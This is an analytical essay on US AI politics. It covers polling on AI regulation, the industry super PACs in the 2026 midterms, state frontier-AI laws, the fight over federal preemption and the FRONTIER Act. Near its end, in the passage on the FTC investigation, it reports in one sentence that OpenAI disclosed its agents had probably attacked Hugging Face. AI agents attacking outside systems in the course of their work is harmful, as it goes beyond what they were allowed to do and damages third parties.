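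The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is useful even to readers who distrust the institute, because its pollsters offered the same ban alongside different alternatives. The ban would prohibit AI more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe. The pollsters surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 through opt-in online panels.

| Choice offered | For the ban | For the alternative |
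|---|---|---|
| Ban more powerful AI, or have no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban more powerful AI, or set mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban local data centers, or allow them with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban local data centers, or allow them with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for banning more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% once voters could choose safety standards instead. Many of the 63% evidently wanted some rules and chose the ban because no milder option was available. Campaigners for and against a ban could each cite an accurate figure from the same survey.

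The public looks far more radical on another question in the survey, where 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Unlike the ban, this policy would permit systems better than today's but still below human level. The two are similar enough that the gap between 82% and 21% is surprising, though respondents could agree with this statement without giving anything up or choosing it over another option.

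The institute's wording probably also increased support for the standards. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. None of the options mentioned a trade-off, such as more expensive services or a delay in useful medicine.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found a similar pattern when it tested replies to the argument that data centers bring jobs and help the country compete with China. The reply that builders should protect consumers and pay their fair share had a net rating of +44, compared with +4 for the reply that the country should slow or stop construction.

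Support for a slowdown is also hard to interpret. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic firm that surveyed 6,594 people online in March, found that 57% said "too fast". In the same survey, 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic, so some respondents probably think AI is moving too fast but are still optimistic about it. Legislators can't tell from either poll whether voters want a legal limit on training or just assurance that someone is paying attention.

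Question wording matters most in the dispute over preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. *Fabrizio Poll* (Reyner, 2025), a survey of 1,000 registered voters for the conservative group Building America's Future, found that they preferred one national AI standard to separate state standards by 53% to 33%. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states regulate it until Congress acts and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Demand Progress' *Poll* (2025), of 2,257 likely voters, found that 70% of Democrats wanted their party's leaders to oppose a preemption bill.

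These results are compatible, because a voter can prefer one national standard and still object to cancelling state laws before one exists. Both sides can therefore claim public support, and whether the public would accept losing the state laws depends on what Congress offers in exchange.

### How much voters care

Estimates of how many Americans care about AI as a political issue range from about 40% to 81%. Much of the spread comes from how pollsters ask the question, especially whether respondents have to weigh AI against other issues.

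Navigator Research asks registered voters which issues the president and Congress should focus on, and reports the share who put each issue in their top five. In its *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025), the shares ranged from 4% to 57%. An issue can score low on this measure even if many voters care about it, because they may care about five other issues more.

In AP-NORC's pre-election poll, about four in ten registered voters said new laws regulating AI should be a high priority for the next Congress, the same share as for investigating the Trump administration (Boston 25 News, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). About eight in ten said the same of lowering the cost of living, and seven in ten of ending the war with Iran. AP-NORC asks about each priority separately, so a voter can rate all of them a high priority.

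After the election, journalists most often quoted a figure from the NBC exit poll. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 56% of voters called data centers either "crucial" (23%) or a "major" factor (33%) in their vote for Congress. The highest figure comes from a poll about AI alone, in which 81% of voters thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan on AI regulation and jobs (Harbath, *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*).

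| Source | What respondents did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Boston 25 News (AP-NORC) | Rated each priority separately | about 40% |
| Nazzaro and Frazin (NBC) | Rated data centers as a factor in their vote | 56% |
| Harbath | Rated the need for an AI plan | 81% |

A voter can give polls seemingly different answers about AI without changing her opinions. A voter who ranks AI sixth, after prices, health care, the war, corruption and immigration, would leave it out if Navigator asked for her top five issues. But she could sincerely tell AP-NORC that AI laws are a high priority, NBC that data centers were a major factor and Harbath's pollsters that candidates need a plan.

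The NBC question also covers more than AI policy. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as asking about "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centers. Either way, someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of losing control of AI would give the same answer. NBC also interviewed people just after months of campaign advertising on the subject. The Free Press Journal also describes a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election, which found strong opposition to data centers, but respondents ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

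The member of Congress in the previous section's hypothetical district needed to know how many people would switch their vote over AI. NBC's 23% is the closest of these figures, but it is still too high. It includes loyal Democrats who would have voted Democratic regardless of data centers, and perhaps some loyal Republicans who like data centers. To measure switching, a pollster would have to ask people whether they would have voted differently if data centers had not been an issue, and many would not know.

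### The AI industry's two campaign networks

Two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums in federal elections, tried to influence how Congress regulates AI. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First launched some months later to oppose it and wants stricter rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), Anthropic gave Public First's side $20 million, though both AI companies stress that they are independent of the groups.

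Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave its money to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million. The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign advertising, but it may free other donors' money for it.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. The plan was to build up an intimidating sum, punish a few opponents and reward friends in both parties, so that other politicians would hesitate to oppose the industry. Such a group does not need voters to agree with it about AI, or even to think about AI. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026) found that the ads usually avoided the subject. In Culpepper's terms, the groups were spending heavily to keep their own issue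 quiet. Their ads told Democrats that a candidate would stand up to Donald Trump, and told Republicans that Trump had endorsed one.

Estimates of total spending vary by source. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, which reported its own figure. Together these exceed $117 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker that found $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The higher total may include races for state office and spending by nonprofits that does not appear in federal records.

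Both networks spent most of their money in primaries. Using federal filings, Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. He and the observers he interviewed think this was because the groups realized how unpopular AI had become. Another explanation is that in a district one party always wins, the primary decides the seat and fewer people vote in it, so each advertising dollar has more effect.

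### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive fight took place in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Alex Bores, a state assembly member running for the seat, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future named him as its first target. Ending his career might deter legislators elsewhere from regulating frontier developers.

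Public First defended Bores and outspent his attackers. Federal filings show about $8.2 million spent against Bores and $13.2 million for him, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending at $15 million. Outside the AI industry, a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Bores's rival Micah Lasher. Including that money, the filings suggest about $18 million went to stopping Bores or electing Lasher.

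Lasher, also an assembly member, had endorsements from Nadler, Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul. On June 23, with 85% of the vote counted, he led Bores 39.1% to 35%. Jack Schlossberg was third with 11%.

Bores told supporters that the "AI oligarchs" had still failed. "They set out to make people afraid to stand up to them," he said (WYSU, 2026). He later told Sledge that the attacks had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Many observers agreed that Leading the Future had helped him by letting him run as the industry's enemy.

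This could be true, although a losing candidate has every reason to believe it. Without the attacks, Bores would have been one of several candidates, running against another assembly member who had the party establishment's support. He would also have lost much of Public First's help, which came because Leading the Future had attacked him. Nobody can say whether the $8.2 million of attacks caused his four-point deficit, since they also brought him money and publicity.

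The race is a poor test of what voters think about AI, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. Leading the Future spent $8 million and got a different Democrat with similar views. The result was a mixed warning to other legislators at best. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote Colorado's and California's AI laws, both won House seats in November with Public First's support. The primary also hurt the network's fundraising. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, another major donor, said he would not give again.

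### Why win rates do not measure influence

Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress (85%) won in November, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit counted. Ten of Public First's 17 (59%) won. Neither percentage is much evidence of what effect the money had.

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 42 winners, 38 from the safe seats and four from the close ones, even if its ads persuade nobody. Now suppose another group backs 17 underdogs who would each have a 40% chance without its help. About seven would win anyway, so if ten do, the group may have put three people in Congress and had more influence than the first group, despite winning a smaller share of its races.

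Big margins can also mislead people about the effect of campaign spending. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 supporting his opponent, and he told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed." Advertising rarely moves that many votes, so a candidate who loses that heavily would probably have lost anyway.

Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays a report in WIRED. Leading the Future's biggest general-election bet was Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Groups linked to it spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million supporting her, depending on the count. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the race.

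Winning candidates may also disappoint their sponsors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First also ran ads for Donalds, praising his apparent opposition to preemption. Both networks could therefore count his win as a success. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's largest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after winning.

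A count of winners leaves out much of what a super PAC hopes to achieve. If, for example, a legislator in Ohio dropped her own AI bill after watching the Bores race, the industry gained something that election results don't measure. Donors also pay for access, and a grateful member of Congress can help weaken a bill in committee without voting against it. The results do show that most of the candidates who needed the money to win lost despite the spending.

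### Did voters punish the AI industry?

Democrats took control of Congress, and several of their most surprising winners had campaigned against data centers. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas after promising a moratorium on data center construction. Voters also approved 40 of 41 local measures restricting data centers that day. An analyst at the asset manager Amundi told Reuters that the election looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

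That is a strong claim about an election held during an unpopular war and a long rise in prices. *Pro-Palestine groups hail historic US midterm victories* (The New Arab) reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance both acknowledged that the war with Iran had contributed to their party's defeat, and that Vance also blamed the cost of living. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes "strong national headwinds" that carried Democrats to victory in places they had not expected to win. Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and a swing big enough to flip the state probably had several causes.

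AI also overlapped with the other issues. Opponents of data centers complained about electricity bills, water and noise, and a voter who blames a data center for her bill is voting on the cost of living as well as on AI. The same is true of someone who expects AI to take his job. These voters may be just as angry with the industry, but cheaper electricity would satisfy some of them without changing how developers train their models.

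CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for caution about how far AI policy decides votes. In its exit poll, most opponents of data centers backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for them the issue did not outweigh party.

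Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) tries to separate views on data centers from party affiliation. The survey researchers who wrote it polled 1,000 adults in August and found that 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. Among all opponents, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican.

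Much of the Democrats' 23-point lead among data center opponents could come from there being more Democrats than Republicans in that group. If the sample had equal numbers of Democrats, independents and Republicans, about 39% of opponents would be Democrats and 27% Republicans. If partisans all voted for their own party and independents split evenly, Democrats would lead among opponents by 12 points without data centers changing any votes.

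The researchers therefore controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics, and still found that opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democrats. This makes it more plausible that the issue affected votes, but can't establish that it did. Anger about prices in August might have turned some voters against both Republicans and data centers. Others may have chosen a Democrat first and then adopted her opinion of data centers. The researchers say only that the Republicans' ties to the industry "may have contributed" to their losses.

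The candidates' results are another test of whether voters punished opposition to AI rules. If they did, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. Stan, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, won a hard-fought district. In these races, party seems to have mattered more than which part of the AI industry backed the candidate.

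Those are only a few races, and the networks chose their candidates for many reasons. A better study would test whether the Republican vote fell further in precincts near a proposed data center than in similar precincts elsewhere. Another would interview the same people before and after the campaign to find out whether those who turned against data centers later changed their vote. Until such studies are done, the fairest conclusion is that AI hurt Republicans somewhat, but that they would probably have lost even without it.

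It is also unclear whether voters punished the AI industry as a whole. Brad Carson, who helps run Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But his group has significant backing from Anthropic, itself a frontier developer. By NDTV Profit's totals, the side that wanted more rules outspent the side that wanted fewer. Anthropic may sincerely believe in those rules, and may also expect to cope with them better than its competitors.

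Voters could thus defeat one group of AI investors and elect candidates backed by another. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that two Democratic operatives formed in June, drew on union members, progressives, and current and former OpenAI employees. It spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates who lost. But the largest funds backed two positions that both assume developers will keep building more powerful AI. The 64% who think AI is developing too fast had no comparable fund.

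### Politicians who moved before the vote

The clearest sign of voters' influence came before the election. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centers. The state shut down its automatic permit system after the advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still going out. His opponent, Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only" and defeated him despite it.

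Abbott changed his public position under pressure, most likely because of the voters. Donalds moved in the same direction despite the $2 million from Leading the Future. Both men belonged to the party of a president who supported the industry, but both apparently judged that the voters were more dangerous to them than the donors. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to reach the same conclusion.

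The industry's donors have also changed their behavior, but so far only in their political giving. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent. The election results did not oblige OpenAI or any other developer to train models more slowly.

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to the election by pointing out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The same rule applies to the national rulebook that his group's donors want. Unless they can get 60 senators to support it, the state laws they object to will stay in force.

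## Whether public demand becomes law

Most American law on frontier AI comes from the states, and since 2025 much of the debate in Congress has been about whether to override it. Supporters of regulation therefore have to pass a state law and then keep Congress from overriding it. Even then, a judge can strike the law down, or officials can delay it or fail to enforce it.

### What the state laws require

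California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest frontier developers and mostly require them to disclose information (Roll Call, *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, 2026). Colorado's AI law covers a wider range of companies. Utah's HB 286, which failed, was similar to the California and New York laws.

| State measure | Main requirements | What an earlier version contained |
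|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, file summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, report safety incidents | Outside audits |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Colorado AI law (replaced May 2026) | Mainly duties to give notice | Safety and testing requirements |
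| Utah HB 286 (failed 2026) | Publish safety and child-protection plans, report incidents within 15 days | |

Illinois passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the main federal bill, groups it with the California and New York laws as "closely related". California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defense in court.

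Companies lobbied against stricter versions of the California and New York laws. California's SB 53 leaves out the accountability for critical harm and the shutdown requirement that were in the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its author, Scott Wiener, also dropped outside audits before it passed. In New York, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to remove the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Both governors also wanted AI investment, so it is hard to say how much lobbying contributed to these changes.

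xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Polis had doubts about the original law even when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change he already wanted.

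SB 53 may not make the leading developers do much that they did not do before. Several of them were already publishing safety frameworks and, as Wei's interviewees noted, offering them as a template for the law. SB 53 made publication mandatory and added reports to the state. But each developer still writes its own framework, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines how dangerous a model must be before the developer has to hold it back. The conditions these laws add are probably a small burden for the more careful companies and a larger one for a developer that would otherwise have published little.

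### The campaign to override state laws

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically regulated AI models or automated decisions. Supporters of the moratorium hoped to avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold by using reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority. If the moratorium had passed, developers could have ignored SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which had not yet become law, until 2035.

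On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the moratorium's opponents. Roll Call reports that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, and then led the effort to remove it. Senators were less united than the vote suggests, because Cruz voted with the majority once he knew he had lost. Supporters later tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again.

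President Trump then tried to weaken the state laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. But only Congress can preempt state law, so the order did not change developers' legal duties. In May 2026, National Law Review reported that the task force existed but that the Commerce Department's review of state laws, due within 90 days of the order, had stalled.

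The White House had more success when it opposed Utah's HB 286 by letter. On February 12, 2026, it told the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, written by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. The president has no veto over Utah's laws, but some legislators from his party evidently did not want to defy him. Fiefia still won a state Senate primary in June, beating a sitting Republican by 69.5% to 30.5%.

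On March 20 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". National Law Review points out that the framework imposed no duties and preempted no state law. It was useful to developers mainly as a guide to what the president might sign.

On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about laws like Colorado's. Under the statement, such a law would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The doctrine of implied preemption lets a court set aside a state rule, even if Congress has not mentioned state law, when nobody could obey both the rule and federal law or when the rule would defeat the purpose of a federal law. But the court decides, and EPIC says the FTC has no authority to preempt anything.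 If the commission adopts the statement, a company in a dispute with a state will have one more argument to make in court.

### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft could preempt all three laws.

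Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and helps run Public First, said the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

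The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, was narrower. It would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers whose spending over the previous three years passed set thresholds would fall into one of two higher tiers, which carry heavier duties.

| Tier | Additional threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
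| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit, register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Hire a licensed inspector to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

The inspector would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because developers expect the technology to cure diseases, and a company could use such enormous predicted benefits to justify a great deal of danger.

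A much tougher provision of the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as helping someone build a weapon that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would let an official halt a training run in this way.

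Whether the secretary used the power would depend largely on the president who appointed him. An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but could not make him act. The bill would also prevent any other federal official from restricting a frontier model on those grounds, making it harder for the rest of the government to respond if the secretary refused.

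The penalties vary just as widely. Operating without registering would cost a developer $10,000 a day. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting or audit rules and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. Willfully defying an emergency order would also be a crime. Over the first nine months (273 days) of 2026, operating without registering would have cost Anthropic $2.73 million. One continuing reporting or audit violation would have cost it at most $273 million, or 0.8% of its $33.2 billion revenue, and defying an emergency order at most $2.73 billion, or 8.2%.

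In exchange for these federal duties, the July version would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at the three frontier laws that states had already passed, despite the word "new". Developers would have had one set of frontier safety rules nationwide. States could still have protected children, regulated how organizations use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

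On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan changed the clause to "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

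The federal rules would then be a minimum for developers. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, a state could not keep a 15-day deadline like the one in Utah's failed bill, but it could require a report within 24 hours. A state law would be harder to judge if it set a 24-hour deadline only for companies with revenue above $500 million. It would be stricter than the federal rule for those companies but would leave out smaller ones that the federal rule covers. Congress would have to say who decides whether such a law is "more protective", or leave that to judges.

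### The route through the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and it was still there in September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Committees will then be the first obstacle, even under Democratic control. Their leaders decide which bills get a hearing and a vote, and several committees could claim authority over AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. A panel might speed up a bill or give its opponents another place to delay it.

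Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, enough to pass Trahan's version without Republican help. They will have 56 Senate seats, so they will need four Republicans to end a filibuster. If Trump then vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House.

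Technology companies could accept the mandatory audits and incident reports that Democrats want in exchange for a single national standard. But the more state laws Trahan agrees to override, the more Democrats she is likely to lose, and a bill that overrides few or none gives Republicans and the industry less reason to support it. Trump has consistently asked for light rules and preemption of state laws, so he might well veto a bill that sets strict federal duties and lets states go beyond them.

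The Senate can reach sixty votes on some AI issues. On November 9, six days after the election, it voted 73 to 25 to advance legislation that deals partly with the effect of data centers on electricity bills, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm also sees support in both parties for safety rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain. Electricity was an easier issue for senators because their constituents already see the cost on their monthly bills.

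People on both sides of the preemption fight doubt that Congress will move quickly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a December 1 discussion between Fiefia, EPIC's director Alan Butler and Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive law could pass within a year, and Butler did not expect the president to sign one by then. Schruers expected some action but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

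### What happens after a law passes

Officials write many of a law's details after it passes, usually after seeking public comment. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A developer that loses the vote in Congress could therefore keep fighting over what the law requires.

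Members of the public have had little visible influence at this stage. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied three government consultations on AI, chosen partly because the governments had published the comments. The United States asked about AI models that anyone can download, Colombia about a national AI roadmap, and Australia about responsible AI. The researchers categorized the people and organizations that responded and looked for evidence that officials had used their comments. They also examined how each government had publicized its consultation and what it had given people to read.

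The US government received 326 comments, or about one for every million residents. Colombia received 73 and Australia 510. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments, while academics sent 57.5% of the Colombian ones. The American notice had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Most people answered only a few, though a company with a policy department could answer them all.

Colombia allowed just over a week for comments on its draft roadmap and published the final version six days after the deadline. The ministry said the comments had improved the document, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes. The American report mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments had affected its conclusions.

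Australia held roundtables and an online town hall, and published a response that linked people's concerns to specific measures. It also set up a temporary expert group, which worked until September 2024. The consultation overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, a scheme that used an algorithm to pursue welfare recipients unlawfully for debts, and this may have encouraged more people to take part.

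Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems a little harsh on Australia, and their method can miss influence that officials did not record. The American report advised against restricting downloadable models for now, which is broadly what the anonymous commenters wanted. The comments may have persuaded officials, or officials may have already agreed with them. Few people took part, so even a government that followed every comment could still be ignoring most of the public.

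Officials can also weaken a law through how they enforce it. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as posted by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would let state attorneys general sue developers for breaking the federal rules. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, states could not file new suits, and courts would have to pause any already filed. The paused suits could resume if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A US attorney general who wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue it and let the case drag on.

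The European Union won praise for passing its AI Act in 2024, then postponed part of it. The act set rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, lending and medical devices, and most of those rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law took effect that postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. European officials said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and companies had also lobbied for more time.

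The same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics fairly well, because legislators acted against abuses that anyone can understand and gave companies extra time on technical duties that few voters follow. But the postponed rules mostly concern how AI is used, so the delay is weaker evidence about whether Europe can limit the training of frontier models.

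### Voluntary promises and an investigation

The Trump administration has also offered alternatives to new law. In May 2026, officials were considering requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. By early June, Trump had signed an executive order that made the reviews voluntary. Mandatory reviews could have delayed a release even if the developer objected.

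On September 29, five weeks before the midterms, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reports, but nobody can enforce it in court.

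Some of these promises sound like the FRONTIER Act's requirements, but the bill would give an auditor access to a developer's records and staff, require the company to publish a redacted report, and bar it from making the auditor's pay depend on the result. A company that refused to comply could face daily fines, whereas one that dismisses an awkward auditor under the accord risks mainly bad publicity. The accord would still matter if it led a developer to accept an outside check that it would otherwise have refused, but signing the accord doesn't show that this happened.

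The FTC has more power to make companies cooperate, because it can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices. On September 30, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to National Law Review, the FTC already applies consumer protection law to companies' claims about the safety of their AI. A developer that advertised its promises under the accord and then broke them might therefore be sued for deception.

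An FTC investigation could make a company more careful about what it promises, or persuade it to promise less. The FTC has no general power to license models or decide when a company may train one, but an investigation could still end in a settlement that restricts what a developer does. The agency has also proposed helping companies escape state rules, so its investigation is a poor substitute for those rules.

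### Does blocking a federal override count as a constraint?

Supporters of state regulation can fairly claim one large success in Washington, the Senate's rejection of the moratorium. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all became law afterward. If the Senate had kept the moratorium, developers could have treated all three laws as voluntary. If these laws make companies report incidents or publish information that they would have kept private, the people who blocked the moratorium deserve part of the credit.

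The filibuster favored the companies when states had hardly any rules for frontier developers, but now it also helps supporters of state laws. Each new state law gives its sponsors and voters something to defend. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said at an event in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption".

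Technology companies act as though state laws matter. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects if businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers AI laws of every kind, so it does not measure what SB 53 costs a frontier developer.

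CCIA also counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies may worry less about any one of these laws than about what the next state will do. That worry could make them more cautious before anyone passes a strict rule, although this effect would be hard to prove.

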